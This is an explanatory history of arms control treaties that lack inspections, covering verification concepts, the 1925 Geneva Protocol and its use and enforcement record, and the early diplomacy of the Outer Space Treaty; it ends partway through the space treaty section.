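# Arms control treaties without inspections, from the 1925 Geneva Protocol to the 1977 Environmental Modification Convention

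## What verification means and how much of it these treaties contain

In an arms control treaty, states agree to limit the weapons they build, hold, deploy or use. Between 1925 and 1977, governments concluded several such treaties, including the five below, without setting up an inspectorate to check compliance. The Geneva Protocol (1925) prohibits the use of poison gas and bacteriological methods in war. The Outer Space Treaty (1967) bars nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and the Seabed Treaty (1971) bars them from the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone. The Biological Weapons Convention (1972), or BWC, bans germ and toxin weapons altogether, including stockpiles. The Environmental Modification Convention (1977), known as ENMOD, prohibits the hostile manipulation of natural processes, such as changing the weather to harm an enemy.

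All five treaties remain in force, and some have very wide membership. The disarmament specialist Jean Pascal Zanders counts 146 parties to the Geneva Protocol as of April 2025 (*The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2025). The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs counts 189 parties to the BWC on its web page *Biological Weapons Convention*.

Only the Geneva Protocol has no verification at all, though people often describe all five treaties that way. The other four give their parties limited rights to observe, ask questions or complain.

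### From evidence to response

Verification is the process of collecting and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement are complying with it. This is close to the definition in *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, and VERTIC, a London research centre.

*Verification*, a mid-1980s book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides the process into finer stages. The first is monitoring, the collection of data from sources such as another state's scientific journals or photographs of its bases. Analysts then process the data and try to identify what happened. If a satellite sensor recorded what looked like the flash of a nuclear test in the atmosphere, analysts would compare it with weather, seismic and radiation records, and their government might ask the suspected state for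 an explanation. SIPRI considers asking an excellent method that governments use too seldom.

The result of verification is usually a probability. SIPRI gives the example of SALT II, a 1979 US–Soviet agreement that forbade either side to modify a missile so that its throw-weight, roughly the load it can carry, exceeded the earlier version's by more than 5 per cent. The available techniques might detect a change that small with only about 50 per cent confidence. More sensitive instruments do not remove the uncertainty, because they also produce more false alarms, in which innocent events look like violations.

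Officials must then decide what the evidence means for their country's security, and here the work becomes political. People agree much more easily on what a photograph shows than on what it means.

SIPRI treats the decision about how to respond to a breach as separate from verification. A government may ignore the breach, perhaps to protect an intelligence source. It may also ask quietly for a change of conduct, accuse the other side in public, retaliate, or leave the treaty. The distinction is useful because a treaty can fail at this stage even when the evidence is perfect. But the response still depends on verification, since, as UNIDIR and VERTIC point out, detection has to come early enough for the other parties to respond. This requirement leads to the idea of a militarily significant violation, which is a breach large enough to change the balance of forces before the other side can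 respond.

### Inspectors, satellites and complaints

On-site inspection means a visit by foreign or international inspectors to the place where a breach might occur. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, regularly inspects commercial and research nuclear facilities and leaves tamper-proof cameras in many of them.

National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote instruments for monitoring other parties to a treaty. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. To check compliance in outer space, the United States launched its own satellites, at a cost of at least $200 million according to *Legal Restraints in Modern Arms Control Agreements* (1972), a survey by an American international lawyer.

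Diplomats usually call inspectors intrusive and satellites non-intrusive. SIPRI finds this strange, and draws an analogy with a householder whose neighbours photograph his property from the air, listen to his telephone calls and question his guests as they leave. In the diplomats' terms, none of this is intrusive as long as nobody sets foot on his land. There is a practical difference, however, because an inspector needs the host state's permission to enter, while no specific rule of international law lets a state forbid others to watch it from space.

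A complaint procedure is a treaty right to raise a suspected breach with the other parties or with the UN Security Council. Its main limit is that the accuser has to supply the evidence. Russia used the BWC's procedure in 2022, after it had invaded Ukraine. It alleged that US-funded laboratories there were violating the convention, called a formal consultative meeting of the parties, and lodged a complaint with the Council. UNIDIR's *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022) records that the United States and Ukraine denied the charge. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) treats the Russian case as part of a disinformation campaign.

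### What an observer would have to see

How much monitoring a treaty needs depends on what it prohibits. The five treaties contain three types of ban, and a breach of each would leave different traces.

A use ban prohibits using a weapon or technique but leaves developing and stockpiling it legal. The Geneva Protocol is the clearest example. Zanders notes that it did not in itself keep states from acquiring and storing chemical and biological weapons, so a warehouse full of gas shells is not evidence of a breach. An observer would have to see an attack or its remains, such as casualties with characteristic injuries, contaminated soil or fragments of munitions. A state attacked with gas can see the attack and has every reason to publicise it. Germ warfare is harder to recognise because an outbreak may have natural causes.

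ENMOD also bans use, but violations are far harder to verify. Article I covers only techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" that a state uses to destroy, damage or injure another party. An observer would have to see the damage, show that it met this threshold, and show that a government had caused it deliberately. Intent would be hard to prove because a deliberate flood looks much like an unintended one.

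A deployment ban prohibits placing a weapon in a given environment, such as orbit or the seabed. The evidence is an object in a place that belongs to no state, so other states can approach it or at least watch it without crossing a border. But finding the object does not prove a breach. Tracking stations can follow a satellite around the earth, but the Outer Space Treaty permits satellites, and whether one breaches the treaty depends on what it carries. On the ocean floor, an observer would have to find a structure and then establish that it held a nuclear weapon or, in the words of the Seabed Treaty, was "specifically designed for storing, testing or using such weapons".

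A possession ban prohibits developing, making or holding a weapon at all. Of the five treaties, only the BWC goes this far. The evidence of a breach lies inside laboratories and factories on a state's own territory. The convention permits microbes and toxins in types and quantities that have a protective or other peaceful justification. Biology is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, so the same organism and fermenting tank can serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme. An observer would have to establish what the work was for, and a single visit may not reveal that.

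### What the texts provide

Reference works disagree about how much checking these treaties allow. In his 2012 comparative table, *Multilateral Arms Control and Disarmament Treaties*, the political scientist Walter Dorn enters "None" under special compliance provisions for both the Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty. SIPRI puts the same two treaties in a group that provides for "unlimited on-site inspection by any party", and neither description fits the texts well.

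Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens installations, equipment and vehicles to representatives of other parties, but only on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Visits require reciprocity and reasonable advance notice. The treaty contains no right of inspection in orbit, where a nuclear weapon would matter most. Under Article X, a launching state must consider other parties' requests to observe the flight of its space objects, and the states concerned agree on the terms. Article IX lets a party request consultation about harmful interference with peaceful activities in space, rather than about hidden warheads.

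The Seabed Treaty provides for more verification than the other four. Its Article III gives every party the right to observe the activities of others on the seabed beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone, provided that it does not interfere with them. If doubts remain, the two states must consult. If the doubts persist, the doubting state notifies all the parties, and those concerned must cooperate on any further procedures they agree on, which may include inspection. As a last resort, a party may refer the matter to the Security Council. A party that admits to owning a suspicious structure can therefore refuse an inspection. But if inquiries among the parties fail to identify the owner, the inquiring state may inspect the structure, and must invite others in the region to take part. The Seabed Treaty is also the only one of the five that expressly lets a party verify by "its own means".

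The BWC grants no right to observe or inspect. The parties undertake to consult one another and to cooperate in solving problems. A party that finds another in breach may complain to the Security Council, and all parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. The convention today has an Implementation Support Unit, which the treaty text does not create. According to UNODA, the unit maintains a document on the parties' additional agreements.

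ENMOD repeats this arrangement with two differences. A state can complain if it has "reason to believe" that a breach is occurring, which is a lower standard, at least on paper, than the BWC's requirement that it "finds" one. ENMOD also adds a Consultative Committee of Experts, which any party can have convened within a month and to which any party may appoint an expert. The committee makes findings of fact and may not vote on matters of substance. Its experts can request information from states and international organisations but cannot enter sites.

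The Geneva Protocol has no verification provisions. It fits on a page and, apart from the prohibition, deals with accession, ratification and entry into force. The UN Secretary-General acquired responsibility for expert assessments of alleged use only in the 1980s, as Dorn notes, and that happened outside the treaty.

The table sets the five texts side by side. The year is that in which each treaty opened for signature.

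| Treaty | Year | Type of ban | Right to observe or inspect | Complaint procedure | Standing body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | 1925 | Use | None | None | None |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | Deployment | Visits to installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, with notice and reciprocity; none in orbit; observation of flights only by agreement | None for the weapons ban; consultation on harmful interference with peaceful activities | None |
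| Seabed Treaty | 1971 | Deployment | Observation beyond the twelve-mile zone; inspection by agreement, or by the inquiring state where no owner can be identified | Consultation, notice to all parties, then the Security Council | None |
| BWC | 1972 | Possession | None | Consultation; complaint to the Security Council | None |
| ENMOD | 1977 | Use, above a threshold of damage | None | Consultation; expert fact-finding; complaint to the Security Council | None; the expert committee meets only on request |

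All five treaties are therefore unverified bans, if the term means that a ban's text creates no routine inspections and no body to monitor the banned activity. Under three of them, a member state can take an unresolved suspicion to the Security Council, which may investigate but is not required to. The United States and the Soviet Union were both permanent members of the Council and could veto any decision to investigate.

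### Washington, Moscow and the inspector

Four of the five treaties date from the Cold War, when the two strongest parties regularly disagreed about inspection. The United States usually demanded inspections, and the Soviet Union usually refused them as espionage. In 1976 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency called verification "the critical element" of arms control. A Soviet delegate told the disarmament committee in Geneva in 1981 that his government opposed "carrying it to absurd lengths". SIPRI, which quotes both statements, notes that they do not logically contradict each other. In general terms, the two governments could come quite close. In July 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American negotiator John McCloy that he favoured reductions in stages with verification to match, according to the Wilson Center archive's summary of *Continuation of a Conversation Between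 N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961). That September the Soviet negotiator Valerian Zorin accepted all but one sentence of an American draft of disarmament principles, according to the notes to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* (1961). The two sides disagreed over allowing foreign inspectors onto Soviet soil. Soviet officials, including Khrushchev, were more relaxed about American reconnaissance satellites, according to a report cited in *Legal Restraints in Modern Arms Control Agreements*. In the West, the demand for proof kept growing. By the mid-1980s several draft treaties remained unsigned, and the usual explanation, almost always from Western states, was that nobody could yet verify them adequately.

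Given that background, we need to explain why the United States signed treaties with so little inspection, and why many smaller states without satellites of their own did too. For each treaty, the questions are why governments accepted the ban and whether they obeyed it. The second is harder to answer without inspectors, because the absence of a proven breach may mean that every party complied or that nobody was able to check.

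## The 1925 Geneva Protocol on chemical and bacteriological weapons

In May 1925, the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, brought delegations from 44 countries to Geneva to regulate the international arms trade. By mid-June the delegates had produced a convention on the arms trade, which never entered into force. Almost as a side effect, they also produced a one-page ban on gas and germ warfare that still binds states.

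A declaration signed at The Hague in 1899 had already banned the use of asphyxiating gases in war, but both sides used them in the First World War. They caused more than 100,000 deaths and over a million casualties, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group in Washington. The peace treaties then forbade Germany to manufacture or import such weapons and placed similar restrictions on Austria, Bulgaria and Hungary.

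No one could work out how to extend that prohibition to other states. In 1920 the League's military advisers concluded that limits on peacetime production would not prevent the use of gas in war, and that laboratory research could not be banned. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of the five main powers likewise thought that states could not prohibit or supervise research into new gases. Most of its members also thought limits on manufacture impractical because industry needed several of the chemicals. The subcommittee proposed banning gas attacks only on cities and other large groups of civilians. The American delegation objected and won a complete ban on use, which became Article V of a treaty on submarines and gas. France disliked the submarine clauses and refused to ratify, so the treaty never took effect. The 1925 Geneva Protocol reused the treaty's wording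 on gas.

### From an export ban to a ban on use

Theodore Burton, the congressman who led the American delegation in Geneva, proposed on 7 May 1925 that states prohibit the export of gases intended for war. He raised two difficulties himself. The ban would require distinguishing war gases from the same substances in industrial use, and it would deprive countries without a chemical industry of weapons their neighbours could still make.

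The export ban failed because of the second difficulty. Brazil's delegate wanted a matching agreement on private arms manufacture, so that non-producers would not be at a disadvantage. General Alberto de Marinis of Italy argued that a trade ban mattered far less than a general undertaking not to use gas, since without that undertaking the producing countries would gain an advantage. (Italy used gas in Ethiopia ten years later.) The conference's military committee agreed. It wrote in its report, which Zanders found in the League's archives, that an export ban "would in no wise stop producing States" from using gas. It also thought it practically impossible to tell industrial and pharmaceutical chemicals from those meant for war. According to an EBSCO reference article, some delegates also worried that rules for trading in gas might make it look like an ordinary weapon.

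The lawyers also could not agree whether international law prohibited the use of gas. This mattered because the draft arms trade convention allowed export licences only for weapons whose use was not prohibited. Hungary cited the peace treaties, while Poland's legal adviser thought the Washington treaty amounted to a moral condemnation of gas.

At the end of May the military committee proposed leaving the whole question to a special conference. Many delegates lacked instructions to go further, and they worried about the Soviet Union, which had declined to attend. De Marinis hoped the Soviet Union might attend a separate conference.

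On 5 June the Swiss delegate, Colonel Lohner, challenged this delay, arguing that the delegates could recognise at once that international law already prohibited chemical warfare. Burton then suggested turning Article V of the Washington treaty into a separate document open to every state. He added that if the delegates could not manage this, President Coolidge was ready to call his own conference. Almost every delegation that spoke supported the Swiss or the American idea, and a drafting committee set to work.

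Several accounts credit France with changing the agreement from an export ban to a ban on use. The U.S. Department of State's official history, *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases*, attributes the change to a "French suggestion". Zanders, working from the conference minutes, describes no such proposal. In his account, the French delegate first asked the military committee to define which chemicals had military uses, and in June he repeated his country's standing demand for collective security against any aggressor. Zanders's account is probably more reliable because it follows the debate meeting by meeting, while the official history gives it one sentence.

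General Kazimierz Sosnkowski of Poland asked at the outset that any decision on chemical weapons also cover bacteriological ones. When the draft of 8 June left them out, he gave a long speech arguing for their inclusion. Poland had reason to take infectious disease seriously. Zanders cites figures of over 400,000 typhus cases there between 1916 and 1923, with more than 140,000 deaths. Burton had no instructions on the subject but accepted the amendment immediately, and no delegate objected.

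The delegates agreed easily, partly because few people expected bacteriological weapons to work. Scientists consulted by the League had reported in 1924 that germs would be hard to confine to a target and might not survive being fired in a shell, though they warned that this could change. Sosnkowski told the delegates that an enemy could manufacture bacteriological weapons "with absolute secrecy", and gave this as a reason to ban their use. Today the same point would be the standard argument that such a ban could not work.

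The contrast helps explain why governments accepted a ban with no checks. They had considered controls on research, production and trade, and rejected each as unworkable or unfair. A ban on use avoided these problems. Nobody had to judge what a chemical factory was for, and countries that might need gas to answer a gas attack could keep it. The ban also satisfied a public that wanted something done, but it let every state keep preparing for chemical war.

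### What the parties promised

The Protocol's preamble states that general opinion has rightly condemned the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of similar liquids and devices. In the operative paragraph, the parties accept a ban on these weapons, extend it to "bacteriological methods of warfare", and "agree to be bound as between themselves". They also promise to persuade other states to join, and the French government keeps the record of those that do.

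The Protocol has no means of verification or complaint and, as Dorn records, no enforcement clause. One of the American drafts for an export ban had called for "adequate penalties" wherever a party had jurisdiction, but that idea disappeared along with the export ban. The usual explanation for the missing clause is that the Protocol belongs to the laws of war, which regulate how armies fight, rather than to arms control. NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a short guide to the agreement, describes compliance as "voluntary", which is imprecise because the duty is legally binding, even though no one is responsible for enforcing it.

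The phrase "as between themselves" makes the Protocol a contract among its members, so a party owes no duty under it to a state that has not joined. On Zanders's reading, it also does not protect a colony or an insurgent group. The Protocol does not cover civil wars either. Most governments and legal scholars now regard the prohibition as part of customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Protocol, but that view took decades to develop.

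### Reservations and the right to retaliate

Many governments made the contractual reading of the Protocol explicit when they ratified it by attaching reservations, which are formal statements limiting what a state accepts. In May 1926, France declared that the Protocol bound it only towards other parties, and would cease to bind it towards any enemy whose armed forces, or whose allies' forces, failed to respect the prohibition. Britain and the Soviet Union followed with similar declarations.

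Other states promised more. The Netherlands, and much later the United States, reserved the right to answer a gas attack with gas but gave up germ warfare against other parties in all circumstances. Germany, Switzerland and Mexico entered no reservations. The lack of a reservation made less practical difference than it seems to, because on the contractual reading a state attacked with gas could reply in kind even if it had not reserved the right.

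In effect, the Protocol banned only first use. Each party could develop and store as much gas as it wished and use it as soon as an enemy broke the rule. A government that wanted to be able to retaliate had to prepare for chemical war in peacetime.

The right to retaliate also partly made up for the missing enforcement clause. The victim of an attack could punish the attacker without asking a committee to confirm the breach. But this protected only countries that had gas and the means to deliver it, or had allies willing to use theirs. The smaller states had complained about this inequality in Geneva.

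Most parties have since withdrawn their reservations, because later treaties forbid them to hold biological or chemical weapons and a reserved right to use such weapons would contradict those treaties. NTI lists 23 states that still have reservations, including China, India, Israel, North Korea and the United States.

### Fifty years in the US Senate

The United States had proposed the Protocol but did not become a party until 1975. The delay was a surprise because the Senate had approved the same wording on gas in the Washington treaty without a dissenting vote, and its Foreign Relations Committee recommended the Protocol in 1926.

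The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, describes a lopsided Senate debate. It opened with a letter from General John Pershing, who had commanded the American forces in France, warning that permitting gas in any form would open the way to "the possible poisoning of whole populations". The Protocol's supporters in the Senate were more timid, stressing that the War Department backed it and that ratification would not stop the country from preparing to fight with gas if attacked. Opponents argued that gas was relatively humane because it had disabled many American soldiers but killed or permanently injured proportionately fewer of them than high explosives had. Senator James Wadsworth, who chaired the Military Committee, called gas "the least cruel" weapon of the First World War.

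The opponents also had a lobby, the National Association for Chemical Defense, formed specifically to stop ratification. The army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry campaigned on the same side. According to the encyclopedia entry *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare*, supporters of stockpiling argued that any ban would be ineffective and that possessing gas was the best deterrent. This was a poor objection to the Protocol, which did not limit how much gas a state could possess. In 1952 the American diplomat Benjamin Cohen gave what may be a better explanation for the change of mood, that by 1926 the United States was retreating into isolationism and distrusted anything that came out of Geneva. The Senate had still not voted on the Protocol when President Truman withdrew it after the Second World War.

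The United States first objected to the Protocol's lack of verification during the Korean War. The Communist side accused the United States of using bacteriological weapons but refused an international investigation. In 1952, the Soviet Union asked the Security Council to call on all UN members to ratify the Protocol. The United States would not agree to prohibit the use of any weapon of mass destruction without a disarmament agreement that had, in the words of the U.S. Department of State, "effective safeguards". The Soviet resolution received one vote, and ten members abstained.

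The final obstacle to U.S. ratification was the scope of the ban. American forces in Vietnam used tear gas and sprayed herbicides on forests and crops, and Hungary charged in 1966 that both practices broke the Protocol. The United States replied that the Protocol did not cover non-toxic gases or herbicides. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly rejected that reading by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions. President Nixon sent the Protocol back to the Senate in August 1970. In the accompanying message, published by the State Department, Secretary of State William Rogers pointed out that the United States had originally proposed the Protocol. But he maintained that it did not cover riot-control agents or herbicides, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee refused to approve it on those terms.

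The Ford administration broke the deadlock in December 1974 without settling the legal question. It kept its interpretation of the Protocol but renounced, as national policy, the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and around American bases. It also renounced the first use of riot-control agents, except in defensive situations to save lives, such as rescuing downed aircrew. The administration's witness admitted that no law would stop a later president from reversing the policy, but he thought the political consequences would make that very unlikely. The Senate approved the Protocol unanimously, and the United States deposited its ratification on 10 April 1975.

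### Italy, Japan, Egypt and Iraq

States have used gas in war on a large scale in at least four conflicts since 1925, and in each the outside world had evidence of what was happening.

Italy, a party to the Protocol since 1928, invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Ethiopia's accession took effect four days later, so both states were bound for nearly the whole war. From December, Italian aircraft dropped and later sprayed mustard gas, which blisters skin and lungs, on soldiers and civilians. A frequently repeated estimate of about 15,000 Ethiopian gas casualties is very rough. Italy presented its attacks as reprisals for Ethiopian atrocities. The Protocol does not provide for this defence, since the Ethiopians had not used gas. The League had already imposed economic sanctions over the invasion itself, but they excluded oil. Emperor Haile Selassie described the gas attacks to the League's Assembly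 on 30 June 1936, after losing the war, and the League lifted the sanctions within weeks.

Japan signed in 1925 but did not ratify until 1970. It therefore had no treaty obligation to China when it used gas there between 1937 and 1945. Chinese accounts put the number of attacks at around 2,000. Many involved irritant agents, but Japanese troops also used the blister agents mustard gas and lewisite, notably at Yichang in 1941. Japanese units also spread plague in Chinese towns, the only large-scale use of germ weapons in the period. The League's Council reminded governments in 1938 that international law condemned toxic gas. In June 1942 President Roosevelt threatened retaliation in kind if Japan continued to use gas against China, but he did not carry it out. The Allies did not pursue the subject at the Tokyo war crimes trial.

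Egypt, a party to the protocol since 1928, intervened in North Yemen's civil war in 1962 on the republican side. Reports of Egyptian gas attacks on royalist villages began in 1963, and the worst came in 1967. An attack on the village of Kitaf that January reportedly killed more than 200 people, and some estimates for the whole campaign reach about 1,400 dead. The International Committee of the Red Cross sent doctors, who found evidence of gas. Egypt denied the attacks, and the UN did not investigate. The legal case against Egypt was weak because Yemen did not join the protocol until 1971 and the victims were one side in a civil war.

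Iraq had joined the protocol in 1931 and Iran in 1929, so it bound Iraq in its war with Iran. From 1983 to 1988, Iraqi forces used mustard gas and then nerve agents, which paralyse the muscles that control breathing, against Iranian troops and towns. Iranian casualties ran into the tens of thousands. In March 1988 Iraq also gassed the Iraqi Kurdish town of Halabja, killing several thousand people. UN experts had confirmed in March 1984 that chemical weapons had been used against Iran. The Security Council condemned their use that month but did not name Iraq until 1986. Several governments hoped that Iran would not win. At President Reagan's urging, France hosted a conference in January 1989, after the war had ended, at which 149 states condemned the use of chemical weapons in general terms.

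Better verification would not have changed much in Ethiopia or Iran. UNIDIR and VERTIC's handbook warns that verification can do little to deter a state willing to accept the consequences of being caught, and for Italy and Iraq those consequences were small. An early, impartial investigation might have mattered only in Yemen, because Egypt could avoid blame by denying that it had used chemical weapons.

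In each case the attacker could also expect little or no retaliation in kind. Ethiopia and Yemen's royalist villagers had no gas, China had little ability to use it, and Iran entered its war with Iraq without a chemical arsenal to match Iraq's. The threat of retaliation was the Protocol's only sanction, so the Protocol constrained states least where that threat was missing.

### Restraint in Europe during the Second World War

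In Europe, by contrast, Britain, France and Germany promised each other to observe the Protocol when the Second World War began, as Meselson records, and none of them used gas on the battlefield against the others. All three had stocks of gas or soon built them up. By the end of the war Germany had thousands of tons of the nerve agent tabun, and its enemies had no equivalent. (The Nazi regime murdered millions of people with gas in extermination camps, but that was not an act of war between belligerents in the Protocol's sense.) There are three competing explanations for why the armies held back.

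Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation for why Germany and the Allies did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. Roosevelt pledged on 8 June 1943 that the United States would not resort to such weapons "unless they are first used by our enemies", which was also a threat to retaliate. German officials suspected, wrongly, that the Allies had discovered nerve agents too. In July 1944, as flying bombs fell on London, Churchill responded by asking his military chiefs to study a gas attack on Germany. They advised against it, partly because Germany would reply in kind.

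Two facts suggest that the threat of retaliation is not the whole explanation. In the summer of 1940, British commanders planned to use mustard gas on German troops if they landed in England, even though this would have broken Britain's promise, its gas stocks were small, and German bombers could reach its cities. That threat did not rule out first use in an emergency. Britain and Germany could also retaliate against each other's cities with ordinary bombs, yet both eventually bombed cities on an enormous scale.

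In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the American political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared three kinds of warfare in the Second World War: gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships, and the bombing of civilians. States had made legal or political commitments to restraint in all three areas before or at the start of the war, but restraint lasted only for gas. Legro attributed the difference to the habits and beliefs of military organisations. The German navy wanted to use submarines against shipping, and the Royal Air Force believed in strategic bombing, so both had plans and equipment ready. Neither the British nor the German army preferred to fight with gas, which was awkward to handle, depended on the wind, and slowed attackers down. Soldiers neglected it, and their forces were not ready when politicians considered using it.

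This explanation fits the early years of the war best. By 1944 the main belligerents had large stocks of gas, so lack of preparation explains less. Churchill's chiefs of staff doubted that gas would be decisive, which is consistent with Legro's picture of unenthusiastic officers, but they also feared German retaliation.

Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), asked why gas had a peculiar reputation when bombs and bullets also maim and armies normally overcome their doubts about a new weapon once it has proved useful. He argued that the repeated legal bans, from The Hague onwards, had marked gas as a weapon that civilised states did not use. Politicians who considered using it knew they would be breaking that norm, and armies had less reason to invest in a weapon they might never be allowed to use. If he is right, the lack of preparation that Legro described was partly an effect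 of the taboo.

Some of the evidence supports Price. When Roosevelt made his 1943 pledge, he said that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed these weapons, although the United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol. But the taboo was far from settled. In 1926 the chairman of a Senate committee had praised gas as the least cruel weapon of the First World War, and in 1944 Churchill dismissed moral objections to it as silly. Price accepted that the taboo had limits. He argued that the language of civilisation made it easier to use gas on people whom Europeans regarded as uncivilised, and he understood Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia in this way.

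The gas attacks on Ethiopia and China fit both accounts, since deterrence theory and a taboo that covers only "civilised" opponents both predict attacks on countries that cannot reply. The discussions in London are more useful because the decision-makers wrote down their reasons. In 1940 the threat of invasion very quickly overcame the supposed taboo. In 1944 the objections that influenced the decision were practical, and the risk of retaliation was among the most important. Fear of retaliation therefore seems to be the strongest single reason for the restraint, at least from the middle of the war. It does not explain why none of the armies had built its plans around gas in the first place, which Legro and Price help explain.

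The Protocol gave governments a simple rule, no gas at all, which each side could adopt in 1939 in an exchange of notes. A rule banning gas only in some places or quantities would have led to arguments about where the limit lay. The Protocol also made any first use a public breach of a promise. These effects were modest, and they depended on stockpiles that the Protocol did not ban.

### The UN Secretary-General's mechanism

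For almost sixty years, no international body was responsible for investigating whether a state had broken the Protocol. Two sets of allegations changed that. In the early 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. UN experts investigated but had little access to the places concerned and reached no firm conclusion. Iran then accused Iraq of using chemical weapons, and Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar sent specialists to Iran in March 1984. They examined patients and took samples, which laboratories identified as mustard gas and tabun.

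The General Assembly turned this improvised practice into a standing arrangement in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it the following year. Zanders regards the Protocol as the arrangement's legal foundation, though states did not amend the treaty. Any UN member state can report a suspected use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons. The Secretary-General may then send a team, drawing on lists of experts and laboratories nominated by governments. The team can interview witnesses, examine the sick and collect samples for analysis. It reports to the Secretary-General, who informs the UN's members.

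The mechanism has no permanent inspectorate and cannot enter a country without that country's consent. It investigates only alleged use, so it cannot search for secret stockpiles, and it cannot impose penalties. The inspectorate of the later treaty banning chemical weapons now conducts most investigations of their alleged use. No comparable body exists for biological weapons, so the mechanism remains the main international means of investigating an alleged attack.

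The best-known UN investigation of alleged chemical weapons use took place in Syria, which had joined the Protocol in 1968. The Syrian government asked for an inquiry in March 2013, after an incident near Aleppo that it blamed on rebels, and then argued with the UN for months over where the team could go. The inspectors were in Damascus when rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the suburb of Ghouta on 21 August. They reached the area within days and found clear evidence of sarin in blood, soil and rocket fragments. Their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired the rockets. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes, and in September Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons, which the Geneva Protocol had not forbidden it to own.

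## The 1967 Outer Space Treaty and nuclear weapons in orbit

No state had put a nuclear weapon into orbit when the United States and the Soviet Union promised in 1963 not to do so, or when that promise became treaty law in 1967. Gas, by contrast, had already been used in war when governments banned its use in 1925. The decision to accept the orbital ban without inspections is the best documented of its kind, at least on the American side, where officials wrote down why they had wanted inspectors and, later, why they thought they could do without them.

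### Orbital bombs and their critics

An orbital bomb is a nuclear warhead on a satellite. A braking rocket would make the warhead drop out of orbit towards its target. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, senior US Air Force generals wanted to start research on such weapons. Their campaign won little support, according to *The Cosmic Bomb*, a chapter by the historian Stephen Buono in a 2025 book from Cornell University Press.

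Putting nuclear weapons in orbit had some serious defenders. Warheads in space could reach their targets within minutes, and satellites would need fewer people and ground installations than missiles or bombers. The economist Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of arms control, thought orbital bombs might make war less likely if they left Khrushchev less sure that he could get away with a surprise attack. He blamed the public's hostility to them on "intellectual laziness".

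Most civilian officials thought intercontinental missiles were better than orbital weapons because they were more accurate and quicker to respond. In 1958 the deputy defense secretary, Donald Quarles, forbade the Air Force to include orbital bombardment in its plans. The CIA judged in 1962 that a Soviet orbital weapon would have minimal military value in the near term, though Moscow might launch one as propaganda. The agency admitted that its ability to identify Soviet military space programmes was "poor".

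The political effect was a greater worry. Khrushchev boasted in 1961 that the rockets that had carried his cosmonauts could deliver other loads anywhere on earth. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid the political problems of having Soviet nuclear weapons permanently overhead.

### Kennedy's question about inspection

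In April 1962 the United States proposed an outline treaty on general and complete disarmament, a plan for all states to give up nearly all their weapons. Its first stage included a ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit. To verify the ban, inspectors would examine space vehicles, states would announce every launch in advance, and an international organisation would look for unreported launches. Few officials expected such a treaty any time soon. That spring Canada's foreign minister surprised the American delegation in Geneva by proposing to ban nuclear weapons in space separately.

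Kennedy ordered a review of the American position in May. His order, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' collection *National Security Action Memorandums*, called for a policy that would allow work on disarmament to continue without restricting or compromising the country's reconnaissance satellites. The United States had been using these satellites to photograph Soviet territory since 1960, the year Soviet air defences shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and it did not publicly admit what they had achieved. Soviet diplomats were trying to have the satellites outlawed.

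The review went to a committee from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, NASA, the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) and the secret office that ran the spy satellites. In July it sent Kennedy its *Report on Political and Informational Aspects of Satellite Reconnaissance Policy* (1962). Every member except ACDA's opposed offering advance notice of launches as a separate measure to reduce the risk of war, because they feared it would help the Soviet Union hide things from the cameras and perhaps attack the satellites. The ACDA member replied that leaving space launches out of the proposal would look suspicious.

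The committee also saw that secrecy was weakening American diplomacy. Negotiators could not tell friendly governments why they resisted apparently harmless proposals, so they risked isolation over points that seemed minor.

On 10 July the National Security Council (1962) adopted most of the committee's recommendations. It decided that the United States could not agree to let others inspect satellites before launch, or to declare each satellite's purpose and equipment. It allowed exceptions for some specifically defined disarmament agreements, and the US plan for general disarmament still called for inspections of launches.

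The US government wanted to inspect Soviet launches but had strong reasons to keep Soviet inspectors away from its own. This is an example of the transparency-security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance may also expose secrets an adversary can exploit. An inspector checking an American rocket for a bomb would have had to look at the payload, which might have been a reconnaissance camera.

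Buono writes that the committee recommended "firm opposition" to the separate ban because Canada's proposal did not provide for inspections. In the July report, however, the members said they could not agree on whether to propose a separate ban even with "appropriate verification controls", and asked that nobody propose one before discussing it with the president. The two accounts are compatible if the members opposed an uninspected ban and disagreed about an inspected one.

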